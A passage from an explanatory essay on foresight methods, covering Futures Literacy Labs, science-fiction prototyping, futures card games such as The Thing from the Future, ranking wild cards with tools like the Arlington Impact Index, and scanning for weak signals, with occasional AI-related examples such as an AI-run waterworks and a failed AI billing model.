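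The group then imagines a future that it neither expects nor has chosen as desirable. In Miller's example, set thirty years from now, schools have become marginal and learning is central to everything. Participants must describe an ordinary day in practical detail. Miller calls the difficulty a "triple estrangement". People are used to thinking about the future only to plan or prepare for it, and they struggle to imagine one without considering how probable it is. They also have to be more abstract and more concrete at once, separating learning from schools while deciding where a child goes at nine in the morning. In the FUTURES project's sample timetable, *Futures Literacy Lab 3h Example* (2023), groups spend ten minutes building the strange world out of paper, balloons and cups. They talk as little as possible so that unspoken assumptions can show in the model.

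In the last phase, participants compare this world with the ones they expected and hoped for, and write new questions about the present. For example, a group concerned with how to pay for more classrooms might now ask who already teaches children outside classrooms.

UNESCO's facilitators had instructions to steer the first phase away from catastrophes and from accounts of how a future came about. Miller considers catastrophes too easy to invent, because everything collapses, and he thinks people do not discuss their assumptions in much depth when they imagine them. He thinks causal accounts take too long and lead to arguments that nobody can settle. The design therefore omits making a strange idea plausible, which Dator considers part of the job. A group worried about disasters caused by advanced AI would have to change the design.

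Much of the UNESCO project used versions of one ready-made strange world, the Learning Intensive Society, which Miller had published in 2004. He acknowledges that this world's lack of roots in the community running the workshop is a "serious disadvantage". Using a ready-made world also makes the results harder to interpret. If the organisers choose a world without schools and participants then notice that they had equated learning with schooling, the organisers' choice has led them to that assumption.

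### From a technology scan to a short story

Science fiction can unsettle assumptions in a similar way. In *Surprising Scenarios*, Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018) borrow two terms from the critic Darko Suvin. A story contains a "novum", something that differs from the real world, and the writer works out what would follow from it. In the best work this produces "cognitive estrangement", in which the fantastic element helps readers discover something rather than escape.

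Stories also require detail that reports can omit. Finn (2025), in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, calls this "speculative specificity": a writer has to decide who owns an invention, who pays for it, who maintains it and where it is installed. A novelist who gives households care robots, for example, has to decide who comes when one breaks down on a Sunday. Each detail makes the whole story less probable. Hauptman and Steinmüller add that writers look for the most striking outcome, not the most plausible one. Westfahl (2009), an expert on science fiction, denies that reading or writing it gives anyone a special ability to foresee the future.

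FESTOS, a European research project on security threats from new technologies, left the story until the end of a long process. The project ran from March 2009 to December 2011, looked ahead to 2030, and covered nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, robotics and new materials, according to nexus Institut, one of the partners. The team began by scanning for technologies at an "embryonic" stage and for the uses and abuses that scientists were discussing. It chose to focus on surprising malicious uses of technologies being developed for good purposes. Experts then rated selected technologies on when they would arrive, how easily terrorists or criminals could abuse them, how likely and how severe the threat was, and which parts of society it would affect most. A threat rated unlikely but severe was a possible wild card.

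At a workshop, specialists in technology, security and foresight looked for combinations such as a world where everyday objects repair themselves and receive remote upgrades, paired with a wild card in which a hostile signal turns self-repair into self-destruction. A participant mentioned in passing that people might sell such goods on the black market. When the team reviewed the results, it changed this to a flea market selling old things that had survived because they contained no nanotechnology. Karlheinz Steinmüller, a futurist who also writes science fiction, invented the characters and plot of the resulting story, "At the Flea Market". It was one of four stories. The page *szenarien ueber szenarien* on his website lists the others as "Cyber-Insects Attack", "The Genetic Blackmailers" and "We'll Change Your Mind".

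Hauptman and Steinmüller recorded these steps, so a reader can tell which parts of the story came from research and which from a chance remark or the writer's taste. If a manufacturer can repair a product remotely, an intruder may be able to sabotage it the same way. This central danger doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and it already applies to cars that receive software updates. Hauptman and Steinmüller advise having a few editors or experts review such stories, partly because a writer can slip in a value judgement through an adjective, but they warn that too many contradictory comments can ruin a story.

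There is little evidence that fiction supplies better ideas than other sources. Hauptman and Steinmüller report that the wild cards and weak signals that iKNOW, another European project, found in science-fiction books were of much the same quality as those from elsewhere. They assume that a European Space Agency study of technologies in science fiction had no direct influence on the agency's planning. Readers can also draw very different lessons from the same story. Hauptman and Steinmüller suggest that Nancy Kress's novels about people who never sleep could be read as a near-satire on the trend towards shorter nights, a forecast of human evolution, or a criticism of information overload.

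Some later projects involve the public or plan for what happens after publication. In a project by SCRIPTS (2026), a research cluster in Berlin, three writers coached participants through building three AI futures, and each writer then wrote a short story based on the sessions. In *Anticipating sociotechnical and ethical challenges of future digital mental health technologies*, Aicardi, Oram and colleagues describe a three-year project that produced two stories and organised their "afterlife". Such planning matters if the stories are meant to change how people think, since they are unlikely to do so if nobody discusses them.

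### Success without forecasts

Practitioners of these methods count an exercise as successful if participants notice an assumption they did not know they were making and can then ask a new question about the present. The scenario itself, such as schools disappearing or household goods turning to dust, does not have to come true. NIFU's *Exploring urban futures of reuse, sharing and repair* (2026), which covers four recent laboratories, describes their aim as enabling participants to "reveal, reframe and rethink" their assumptions. Miller separates finding new questions from deciding what to do about them, and the UNESCO workshops often ended before participants decided anything.

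The evidence from participants is favourable, but it comes from the organisers. Martin Rhisiart's case study, which follows Miller's chapter, describes a laboratory for senior researchers in cultural heritage. They said during and after the event that it was exceptionally effective at revealing key assumptions and new directions for research. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Futures Lab byStudents* reports that only a minority of students initially felt at ease challenging dominant assumptions about the future, and that this confidence more than doubled after seven workshops. But students can become more confident about challenging assumptions without getting better at finding the ones that matter. Participants may also have some reason to call a workshop worthwhile because they gave up a day to attend it.

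The standard is therefore easy to meet. If twenty people spend three hours building a strange world out of balloons, at least one of them will probably say that it changed how they see things, and the organisers can call that success. The Unenumerated blog post *how to save yourself from chasing* (2009) criticises futurists more generally. It argues that people can invent a near-infinite number of claims that nobody can disprove, so any one of them is almost certainly false. This would follow if people picked such claims blindly, but someone who proposes a strange future for a stated reason has narrowed the choice. The post also calls artificial intelligence conveniently unfalsifiable, but a planner who had ignored the subject for that reason would have missed a great deal. More usefully, the post advises that anyone who predicts something will happen in thirty years should be able to explain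 why people who predicted it thirty years ago were wrong.

Facilitators can design a workshop to test whether a ridiculous scenario helps. Before it begins, participants write down a decision they face and everything they think it depends on. Afterwards they write a new list, and someone who did not attend checks whether it contains a new assumption that the decision really depends on and that there is reason to doubt. A second group spends the same time discussing the same decision without the scenario, much as laboratory studies of creativity compare people given different instructions. If the second group finds as many such assumptions, the scenario added nothing. Asking participants whether they were satisfied cannot replace that comparison. A task force of the Association of Professional Futurists (APF) has developed resources to help its field evaluate foresight.

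An idea can also fail by Dator's own standard, if futurists search for evidence and cannot make it plausible or actionable. Some ridiculous ideas are also specific enough to fail as forecasts. Dator gave a decade for the end of the campus university, so people could see that he was wrong.

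## Card games and random prompts

When a facilitator asks for ridiculous ideas, people have to decide what is ridiculous and may fall back on jokes they already know. Several designers instead print ordinary words on cards, shuffle them, and have players imagine a future that fits whatever combination comes up.

### The Thing from the Future

Stuart Candy, a futurist and design professor, and Jeff Watson, a professor of games, published the card game *The Thing from the Future* in March 2014 through Situation Lab, the research unit they run. Players describe an object that could exist in a possible future. The free printable edition (Candy and Watson, 2015) has 192 cards in four suits.

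| Suit | What it sets | Cards | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc | The type of future and its distance from today | 24 | Collapse, a generation away |
| Terrain | A topic or place | 57 | Childhood, Oil, The Zoo |
| Object | The kind of thing to invent | 57 | Beverage, Law, Passport |
| Mood | How the thing might make someone feel | 54 | Disgust, Relief, Nostalgia |

The Arc cards combine Dator's four types of future (growth, collapse, discipline and transformation) with six time horizons, from a few years to a millennium.

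Two to six people can play. The dealer gives each player twelve cards, and they take turns laying cards on the table until there is one from each suit. Everyone then silently writes a short description of a thing that fits all four cards. They share their answers, and whoever wrote the group's favourite wins the cards in play. The player with the most cards at the end wins. In a class at the MIT Media Lab, the cards were growth in a few years, the zoo, a beverage and disgust. One player proposed a drink from an animal rights group that makes people feel the suffering of a caged animal.

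Chance has less influence than one might expect with a shuffled deck. A hand of twelve contains between three and four Terrain cards on average, so a player can usually hold back Zombies and play Work.

How the winner is chosen also shapes the results. The instructions ask for the "most interesting, funny or thought-provoking ideas", so a funny idea can beat a more important one. Some hosts have changed how they choose. In UNESCO and UN Global Pulse's 90-minute version, *Thing from the Future* (2023), the dealer reads the answers aloud without names and players vote for the most provocative. At a youth summit in the Philippines, a panel eliminated any objects that already existed or had appeared in science fiction, then picked the best of the day. None of these rules rewards players for explaining how their idea would come about.

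Candy and Watson later simplified the game. Some early versions had two options on most cards, which allowed more combinations, but players often overlooked Mood because they had too much to combine. Candy (2015) explained this beneath a blog post, also called *The Thing From The Future*. The second edition, which Situation Lab prototyped in 2017 and released in 2018, has only three suits: Future, Thing and Theme. Mood words such as "Grotesque" or "Thrilling" now appear on the Future cards. The designers also dropped the time horizon and printed linking words on the cards so that three of them read as a phrase.

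### Multiplying the cards

The number of possible prompts is the product of the number of cards in each suit. For the printable deck, that is 24 × 57 × 57 × 54, or 4,210,704, and one more Terrain card would add 73,872. A person who spent thirty seconds deciding whether each prompt made sense, working forty hours a week without a holiday, would need almost 17 years to finish. Nobody has judged most of these prompts, and most will never come up in a game.

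Morphological analysis, a formal method of building scenarios, starts from a similar set of options, but analysts then compare the options in pairs and discard contradictory combinations. The printable deck contains 13,437 pairs of cards from different suits, which one person could check in about 112 hours at 30 seconds a pair. Few pairs would fail, because Candy and Watson designed the suits to be compatible. But the absence of a contradiction does not make a pair, such as a beverage and a zoo, worth a planner's time. Candy accepts that some combinations are more fruitful than others and that the game does not replace proper scenario work. UN Global Pulse's *The Collective Dreaming Deck* (2025) also gives its cards a limited role, before a team moves into hands-on strategy.

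Having many prompts doesn't make a deck strange. The three-suit edition has just under 40,000 prompts, about one per cent as many as the most complex version, and its designers find it more playable. The printable deck's prompts are all combinations of the same 192 cards. Its Terrain cards include Robots and Drones but not artificial intelligence, so that subject comes up only if players think of it themselves.

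One remedy is to let participants write the cards. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 25 spent three days making the McGuinness Institute's *ForesightNZ playing cards* (2016), a deck about events and trends that could shape New Zealand's long-term future. This changes whose vocabulary goes into the deck, but a random draw is still limited to cards that someone thought to write.

### The designers' case for chance

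Candy's argument for the game does not depend on every prompt making sense. People often discuss the future in abstractions such as growth or decline, but the cards make them describe a particular drink, law or passport. Watson holds that limits both inspire creative solutions and are necessary for them.

Drawing cards at random also relieves players of responsibility for absurd ideas. A player who proposes a disgusting drink for zoo visitors is responding to the cards, so the idea isn't treated as her own, as it would be at a planning meeting. Candy adds that people often reject a scenario's premise, but card players are used to making the best of a bad hand. In an interview on indienova's *Bio of Stuart Candy*, he said that the word "game" itself helps put people in a useful frame of mind. This may matter most to people who have to be careful in public. Lyons (2018) reported in *CMU’s Candy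 Unleashes “The Thing From the Future” at SXSW* that Candy used the game at the South by Southwest festival to help teach American mayors to think like futurists.

Candy also argues that the cards have high potential for producing useful ideas if Dator's law about ridiculous ideas is true, but this argument applies the law in reverse.

### What other designers leave to chance

Some decks contain only subjects that somebody has already researched. *Drivers of Change*, by the engineering consultancy Arup, covers the top 25 drivers of change for each of its topics. A library's entry for the 2009 set, *Drivers of change*, lists 175 cards on seven topics, including energy, water and poverty. Each card has a question on the front and data on the back, according to The Index Project's *Drivers of Change*. A random draw from this deck determines which documented trend a group discusses next. It can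 take an engineer away from her usual subject, but only to one that Arup's researchers have already studied.

Other decks contain ready-made shocks. The *Driving Forces Cards* from the Singapore government's Centre for Strategic Futures include 17 forces that may shape the world of 2040 and five wild cards, which officials can use to stress-test a policy. Pairing one wild card with one force gives only 85 combinations, so an official could read them all beforehand and remove the pointless ones. In a game run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, events that arrive during play may disrupt or accelerate the trends that players have predicted, according to the agency's *STEEP Disruptors & Odds Poster* (2023). These events test a forecast that players have already made, whereas Candy and Watson's players start from nothing.

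Software can also deal the cards. In Toronto Metropolitan University's *Play “Thing from the Future”*, each student draws a hand on a web page and the group votes on which hand to use. The vote reintroduces choice after the random draw, so a cautious group can pick the hand it finds least uncomfortable.

In a well-shuffled deck, Lotion is as likely to come up as Law. A language model tends to produce whatever its training has made likely, so a simple request for a random future may well produce a familiar one. Researchers have tested how similar such outputs are. However, a model can write a paragraph connecting the elements of a prompt, which players of a card game have to do themselves. *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond* (2022) describes a workshop in which 45 students in two groups wrote stories about automated work in 2040. The researchers studied how students incorporated AI-generated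 text. They also rated the stories from both groups, providing a comparison that accounts of card games usually lack, although a good story may not be useful to a planner.

### A round about advanced AI

Few of these decks are specific to AI. Unterleitner's *Perspective AI* (2019) is a discussion game in which players aged 12 and over put case studies in order and talk about responsibility for new technology. Researchers also use general decks. For *Generative AI and News Consumption* (2025), the five-person design team and ten other researchers invented AI-based news applications using one deck to encourage play and another to raise ethical questions. They also had four fictional news consumers and a short list of what AI could already do, so the cards did not have to provide the technical knowledge.

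A group can adapt The Thing from the Future by fixing the topic and using the cards to vary the rest. For example, five town council officials might agree to imagine a future in which AI systems run most public services, then lay down the cards "Discipline in a decade", "Water", "Ritual" and "Relief".

The first answer that comes to mind is a ceremony in which engineers bow to the waterworks computer and everyone is relieved when the taps run. It fits all four cards and might well win the round, but nobody has explained why the engineers would bow.

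For the second answer, the players must state a mechanism. The law requires the waterworks to switch off its AI system one day a month and run the pumps by hand, and the town is relieved when the water stays clean. The law exists because operators who never run the plant lose the skill, and those who once had it retire. Without practice days, the council could find after ten years that the system was making dangerous mistakes and nobody could take over. Airlines face a milder version of this problem with pilots who rely on autopilot.

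The council can also check the second answer by asking the waterworks how many of its staff have run the plant by hand and when they last did so.

Changing one card at a time helps show what the draw contributed. If Flight replaces Water, the idea still works with pilots instead of plant operators, so Water supplied only the setting. If Lotion replaces Ritual, the idea no longer works, because Ritual made the players think of something people do repeatedly, which led them to practice. Discipline suggested a law, and Relief suggested that something could go wrong. None of the cards mentions lost skills, retirement or the difficulty of switching off a system that people depend on; the players added those from what they knew about work.

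The players might have reached the same idea in five minutes if someone had asked them directly what could stop the council from switching the system off. A single round is not enough to compare card prompts with direct questions, but experiments on random stimuli can do so.

### What happened when people played

Most published accounts come from the people who ran the sessions. The most detailed comparison of decks is FoAM's *Futures Card Games*, by facilitators who tried three decks with students in Hasselt, Belgium, in November 2014. Two groups of 18, each split between three tables, played for 45 minutes. Students with The Thing from the Future needed almost no supervision after a practice round. Their ideas included a postal system that uses pheromones in a collapsed world, and homes built from discarded prostheses to avoid property tax. The cards may have made these students less embarrassed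 to propose ideas, but they were still too timid to say openly that one idea was better than another, so the facilitators introduced a secret ballot.

A more complex deck, Design Fiction, confused most students at first. Once they understood it, their discussions became deeper and more reflective than those in the other two games. Early discussions tended to close off possibilities, and questions about how the cards connected with the students' ideas opened them up again. This suggests that making those connections mattered more than which cards the students drew. But the facilitators took no measurements, and no group did the same task without cards.

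At the Philippine summit, about 100 school students played the game at ten tables as part of a Futures Literacy Laboratory on leadership. Despite the random prompts, they kept inventing functional objects for problems they already knew about, such as disease, lack of space and too little time with family. The facilitators saw little exploration of futures that broke with the present. Afterwards, 98 of 102 respondents said their understanding of leadership had changed, but they were judging the whole workshop, not just the game, and there was no comparison group.

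Other accounts provide even weaker evidence. *AI Future Envisioning with PLACARD* (2024), by Tedeschi, Corneli and colleagues, describes a session on AI's future with three attendees in the room. They played The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, which *Patterns, anticipation and participatory futures* (2020) describes as a deck for collectively imagining transfeminist technology. *When happy accidents spark creativity* (2022) covers a larger event at the MIT Media Lab, where more than 64 people worked in pairs. Each person chose a sector, and each pair imagined a better future at the intersection of their two sectors. Generative AI then turned the 32 visions into images. The researchers tested whether participants could identify the image made from their own prompt among four, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. This test measures how well an image matches a text, but not whether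 the vision contains a new idea.

Random prompts can reveal players' habits even when the ideas are poor. If the cards change every round but the answers stay similar, the similarity must come from the players or the deck. The facilitator of a game with futures students in Finland reported, in a comment on Candy's post, that the group had noticed its own tendencies, including dark humour and "superficial realism". Candy considers the chance to observe such habits one of the game's main benefits for teaching. A facilitator could give the same prompts to a second group, and any habit that appeared in only one group would probably come from its members.

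## The case for listing and ranking wild cards

Planners who use wild cards list many possible events, such as a pandemic or the sudden failure of a power grid, then rank them and prepare for those near the top. Hauptman and Steinmüller think people often miss a major surprise simply because they deny that it could happen. If so, someone could have described the event beforehand, and a written list would have made it harder to ignore.

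### The 1992 report and Petersen's catalogue

Three institutes introduced wild cards to foresight in a joint 1992 report, mainly about business: BIPE Conseil in France, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, and the Institute for the Future in the United States. According to the reference site doc.surf, they defined wild cards as events with "a relatively low probability of occurrence but a likely high impact". This definition leaves open how high the impact has to be.

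John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American research organisation, extended the idea beyond business in his 1997 book *Out of the Blue* and set a demanding standard. According to the essay *Wild Cards*, adapted from the book, a wild card is global and directly affects the human condition. It may disrupt things for better or worse, no single institution or person can control it, and it moves fast. The speed requirement excludes many important surprises. When large numbers of American women took paid jobs in the 1950s, the change was unexpected and greatly affected families and the economy, but it was gradual enough for society to adjust. The baker's flooded street is excluded because it is not global. Hauptman and Steinmüller are less strict and accept events that affect one country, age group or industry.

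Petersen's examples include a source of clean and unlimited energy, an epidemic that kills a large part of the world's population, and a rapid transition in Africa towards either anarchy or prosperity. Artificial intelligence is on a separate list of developments that could trigger a wild card, along with nanotechnology and contact with alien life. The AI entry describes machines that "increasingly possess attributes of sentient beings". A planner can do little with this description because it leaves out what happens, to whom and how quickly.

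Petersen's first rule is that thinking about a wild card has no value once it has happened. The essay adds that a possible event becomes less threatening as people learn more about it, because the solutions become obvious. That may be true of a burst water main, where an engineer can find out which valve to close, but it is less true of an epidemic, where people may know the solution and still be unwilling to pay for it.

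### The iKNOW collection

From 2008 to 2011 the European Union funded iKNOW, probably the first publicly funded international project devoted entirely to wild cards and weak signals. It was meant to supply a method for analysing them. According to the project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, most futurists use wild cards to wake up an audience and then go no further, because little of the analysis is formalised or reproducible.

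The team collected more than a thousand wild cards and weak signals and selected 60 of each for closer study. Experts then rated the selected wild cards online, scoring from 1 to 5 how much priority policymakers should give each event, both within ten years and later, and how strongly it would affect eight areas, including the economy, security and ecosystems. They also judged how well prepared decision-makers were and chose research strategies that might help.

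The collection varies widely, as three of its cards show:

- Shops start selling an affordable "invisibility spray", which people treat as fun until armies find uses for it.
- The leading political party in the United States sets up a lottery to reduce the population. Winners enjoy a period without worries, and "the price is a sweet death" by injection.
- The world comes to depend on fuel made from algae, and then "a new type of airborne algae pathogen" destroys the supply.

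The algae card is the easiest to support with precedent, because diseases have often spread through staple crops, as potato blight did in Ireland in the 1840s. The lottery card leaves out how a party that proposed it could win an election.

Hauptman and Steinmüller report that the experts considered decision-makers very poorly prepared in general, even for wild cards that they rated as highly important. This is the experts' opinion, since nobody inspected any plans. Experts who take part in a survey about neglected surprises may also be inclined to think that officials neglect them. A government without a plan for the death lottery has not necessarily made a mistake, because preparing for a wild card is worthwhile only where the benefits would justify the cost.

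Another difficulty, shown by the Finnish part of the survey, is that some listed wild cards are too likely to meet the usual definition. In *iKnow Delphi 2.0 / National Survey*, Myllylä, Sajeva and colleagues (2011) analysed ten wild cards on food and energy, using answers from 51 people. None reached "high" importance for Finnish science policy. Respondents thought that two of them, "A Killer Water Filter" and "Gas from Trash", were likely in the long term, and pipelines in the Kouvola region already carried gas made from waste. Learning that officials are unprepared for a likely development is still useful, but an ordinary forecast could have provided the same warning.

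### Scoring the impact

Petersen's Arlington Impact Index ranks wild cards by seven factors that experts score numerically. The table applies these factors to an invented event in which an AI model that thousands of firms use for billing and deliveries suddenly stops working.

| Factor | What experts judge | The failed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Whether the event lies in the near, medium or far future | Near |
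| Reach | Whether it is local, regional, national or global | Global |
| Vulnerability | How exposed the affected system is | High where nobody can do the work by hand |
| Certainty of outcome | How well people can foresee the results; more uncertainty raises the score | Uncertain, as few firms know which models their suppliers use |
| Opposition | Whether people would oppose or support the outcome | Strong opposition |
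| Rate of change | Whether change takes days, months, years or decades | Days |
| Power | How close the change comes to a person's essential being | Low for a late parcel, high for a late medicine |

The factors do not include probability, so two events with the same score rank equally even if one is a thousand times more likely. A planner has to consider probability separately.

The ranking can also depend on how the planner combines the scores. Suppose one event scores 3 out of 5 on all seven factors, while another scores 5 on four factors and 1 on the other three. Adding the scores puts the second event ahead by 23 to 21, but multiplying them puts the first ahead by 2,187 to 625. Hauptman and Steinmüller accept that foresight teams may change the factors or use another method, so a planner could try several methods and trust only the parts of the ranking that stay the same.

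### Events that are likely but not believed

The futurist Oliver Markley added credibility to the usual questions about probability and impact. The foresight company Shaping Tomorrow uses his four types, all of which have a high impact:

| Type | Probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | High |
| II | High | Low |
| III | High | Disputed |
| IV | High | High |

Type I is the classic wild card, an event that people consider possible but improbable. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (Bengston, 2023) quotes Markley's description of Type II as an event that experts consider probable if present trends continue, but that has "low credibility for non-expert stakeholders of importance". Shaping Tomorrow adds the "elephant in the room", something that is already happening although people dispute whether it is real or important.

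Type II matters for AI because developers and testers often see what a system can do long before the people it will affect do. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, people who had tried it could reasonably expect students to hand in machine-written essays before long. Few schools planned for this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and New York City's public schools blocked it in January 2023, then lifted the block in May. Watching the software write an essay might have helped a head teacher who had never seen it, but a more exact estimate of the probability would not have.

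For a Type I event, planners can study its probability and consider insurance, but for a Type II event they have to find out why people do not believe the warning. Markley suggested asking experts to recommend other experts, then asking all of them how likely the event is, what it would disrupt, why non-experts doubt it and what might change their minds.

This approach relies on experts whose judgement deserves trust. Experts disagree about some of the most serious possibilities, such as people losing control of an AI system, so somebody has to decide whose probability to use. Many of the best-informed people also work for companies that sell AI, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt both their warnings and their reassurances.

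Low credibility can also become an excuse for weak evidence. The futurist Andy Hines lists some of Markley's explanations for why people disbelieve a warning, including disinformation, taboo, censorship and the poor reputation of the person giving it. These explanations leave out the possibility that the evidence is weak, so the inventor of an absurd theory could use them to claim that it is Type II. A planner should also ask the experts what evidence would make them withdraw the warning.

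Bengston gives an example of people rejecting a scenario without examining it. In 1940 the American officer Matthew Ridgway wrote a war game in which an enemy made a surprise attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers refused to play, calling the attack "so improbable that it did not constitute a proper basis for maneuver". Japan attacked the fleet there in December 1941. Like the example of the nineteenth-century physicists, this one was chosen with hindsight.

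### Whether some wild card is almost certain

Steinmüller's main argument for paying attention to wild cards is about them as a group. He and Hauptman argue that each event is improbable, but there are many of them and every year adds more. The further ahead people look, the more likely at least one is to occur, so wild cards will largely shape the long-run future.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a list contains 100 wild cards, each has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, and no card affects the chance of another. Over ten years, the chance that none of them happens is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, once for each card in each year. That is about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one is:

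1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%

Real wild cards are seldom independent. Five of the ten cards in the Finnish survey involve fuel from algae: the fuel replaces oil, Australia becomes the world's biggest energy producer, the algae use up the phosphorus that farmers need, a disease strikes the algae, and the fuel industry attracts terrorists. None of the five will happen if algae never become a major source of fuel.

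Suppose the 100 cards form ten groups of ten, and all the cards in a group happen together or not at all. Each card still has a 0.5% chance a year, but the chance of at least one in ten years drops to about 39%. The average number of events per decade stays at about five, because they arrive ten at a time. An organisation that could cope with one surprise every two years might not survive ten at once.

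Petersen's essay describes another kind of dependence, in which one wild card triggers another. An environmental disaster might start an epidemic, and the resulting quarantines might ruin the airlines. If each card keeps its own 0.5% chance and can also be triggered by others, the 99.3% chance of at least one event does not fall, and the first event is likely to trigger others.

The probabilities are also guesses. No records exist from which to calculate the yearly chance of a death lottery, and few people could say whether it is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000. Imagining an event may make it seem more likely. If the true chance is a tenth of the guess, the result changes as much as it did with the groups.

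| Invented assumptions | Chance of at least one wild card in ten years |
|---|---|
| 100 independent cards, 0.5% a year each | 99.3% |
| Ten groups of ten cards that happen together, 0.5% a year | 39% |
| 100 independent cards, 0.05% a year each | 39% |
| Ten groups of ten cards that happen together, 0.05% a year | 5% |

The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) makes a related argument, that extreme scenarios are worth studying because shocks are increasingly common and trends have become less reliable guides. More frequent shocks would raise the figures in the table, but the yearly chances they are based on would still be guesses.

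Even a 99.3% chance that at least one card happens does not help an organisation choose which to prepare for. With the original numbers, each card has only about a 5% chance of happening within ten years. If an organisation prepares for five cards, there is a 78% chance that none of them happens in that time. Hauptman and Steinmüller raise this objection themselves. They admit that it has no easy answer, and suggest ranking the cards and watching for weak signals.

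Shaping Tomorrow also suggests using each card to test how well an organisation would withstand similar shocks. The baker could save three months' rent, which would help her after a flood, a fire or a long illness. If one measure helps with 30 of the 100 cards, she has a 78% chance of needing it within ten years, assuming again that the cards are independent. A planner can therefore rank measures by how many cards they cover, but should count related cards as one. Otherwise, five stories about algae will make protection against algae failure look five times as useful as it is.

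### Fourteen wild cards for European transport

Evidence from actual use is limited. A 2013 master's thesis by Bruno Silva, also called *Wild Cards*, found 71 articles on the subject, 65% of them theoretical. Companies seldom publish their own exercises. In *Venturing into the Wilderness*, Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues (2009) drew on two exceptions, in civil aviation and investment banking, which had included wild cards from the start. They linked both cases to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and argued that such work helps a company make robust decisions under pressure from an unexpected shock.

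*Wild cards in transport* (Hauptman, Hoppe and Raban, 2015) gives a fuller account of a public exercise, from RACE2050, an EU project on the future of Europe's transport industries. The team collected ideas from publications, interviews, brainstorming sessions and iKNOW, then chose 14 wild cards about technology, geopolitics and behaviour. Some pointed in opposite directions, such as ground transport faster than 1,000 kilometres an hour and a mass movement for slow travel.

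In January and February 2014, 281 experts took part in an online survey, and between 42 and 69 of them answered for each card. They rated the likelihood of each event in five periods, from the present to after 2050. They also rated its effects on aviation, road, rail, shipping and space transport, how vulnerable each industry was, and how long the full impact would take to arrive. They then judged how important it was for EU decision-makers and industry managers to prepare.

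By the median rating, 12 of the 14 events would have a high or very high impact on at least one industry. The experts thought all of them unlikely before 2020, but gave some a high likelihood by 2040 or later. In a footnote, the researchers concede that an event rated that likely is not strictly a wild card, though it can be a wild card in an earlier period and likely in a later one.

The ratings of importance partly favoured developments already under way. The experts considered a Europe-wide traffic-control system likely and rated preparing for it as very important. They gave low importance to flying cars and to vehicles made of self-repairing materials. If planners keep only the top of such a list, they may discard the strangest cards and return to extensions of present trends, which is the continuity bias the list was supposed to correct. One exception was the abandonment of computer-based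 transport systems after repeated cyber-attacks, which the experts thought unlikely but suggested could be very important for industry managers to prepare for.

The starting list had a similar bias. Because driverless cars came up so often in the interviews and brainstorming sessions, Hauptman, Hoppe and Raban no longer considered them wild and added a ban on human drivers in certain areas. When they compared the cards with a separate analysis of the industry's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, they noticed that the experts had proposed none about markets or the economy. None of the 14 was a pandemic, either. Academics made up 62% of the respondents, and most respondents came from the United States, Europe and Israel. The researchers did not think the absence of respondents from China or Japan lowered the quality of the results, but people there might have been more likely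 to suggest a new competitor for European carmakers.

Bengston objects that the method takes a lot of work, asks much of busy experts and produces a list only once. To keep such a list useful, someone has to check whether any of the events is becoming more likely. The survey therefore asked for early signs of each event. Respondents suggested watching for conferences where hackers show that they can attack cars and planes, which could give managers time to act. Other signs would come too late, such as half of all road vehicles being electric, which was suggested as an early sign of a future in which all road transport is electric.

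## The case for scanning for weak signals

Planners can watch for signs of a wild card they have already listed, but many scanners start without a list. They read widely, collect whatever seems odd, and ask what it might be an early sign of. They expect large changes to show some sign beforehand, and an organisation that notices it has more time to act.

### Responding by degrees

*Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) points out that most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis of the 1970s already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Ansoff thought the problem was timing. A firm that waits for information good enough for a full strategic plan will often be too late, but earlier information is too vague to plan with.

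Ansoff's remedy was to start with cheap measures that keep options open, then commit more as knowledge improves. Hiltunen (2010) reproduces his five levels of knowledge. The table applies these levels to the baker, and the responses in it are invented.

| Level of knowledge | What the baker knows | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| A sense of turbulence | Trade feels different, but she can't say why | Write down what customers tell her |
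| The source is known | The offices may be emptying | Compare weekday and weekend takings |
| The shape is concrete | The largest employer will give up two floors next spring | Ask for a clause that lets her leave the lease early |
| Responses are worked out | She has costed a delivery service | Try deliveries one day a week |
| The results can be forecast | The trial shows what deliveries earn | Move the business or stay |

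Cheap measures make sense even when the evidence is poor. Suppose the clause costs £1,500 and would save her £40,000 if the offices emptied. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of that is above 3.75%. If she spent £30,000 on a delivery kitchen that would save the same amount, the chance would have to be above 75%.

The scheme works only if knowledge improves gradually enough to leave time for each step. Sudden events can take a firm from the first level of knowledge to the last in a day, by which time the cheap options are gone. Hiltunen also finds Ansoff's full matrix of knowledge and responses hard to use, partly because people struggle to say how strong a signal is. She cites Nikander, who complained that Ansoff gave no research basis for his ideas.

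### Three filters

A firm can receive a warning and still do nothing. Ansoff described three filters that information must pass before an organisation acts on it, and *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) explains how each one works.

The surveillance filter consists of the methods an organisation uses to collect and analyse information. Staff who read only the trade press will miss whatever it leaves out. The mentality filter consists of the beliefs through which managers interpret what reaches them. *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021) gives the example of Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who dismissed the iPhone as too expensive and inconvenient when it launched in 2007. According to van Veen and Ortt, he did not know about the new subscription model that would make the phone affordable to many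 people.

The power filter operates when managers ignore or delay a warning because they would lose importance if it were true. For instance, the head of a claims department has a reason to withhold a report that AI systems could soon settle most claims.

Opening the filters lets in irrelevant material as well as weak signals. Ilmola and Kuusi distinguish a filter's width, the variety of signals it lets through, from its depth, how closely people examine them. They proposed that an open question widens the filter, and that group discussion deepens it but narrows it, because people settle on a shared account. In 2004, for an energy company looking for new ways to grow, they collected anonymous observations from qualified staff, then sent each participant 40 of them, chosen at random, to assess. Anonymity makes it safer to report an unwelcome observation, but the same managers still decide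 whether to act on it.

### What a weak signal is

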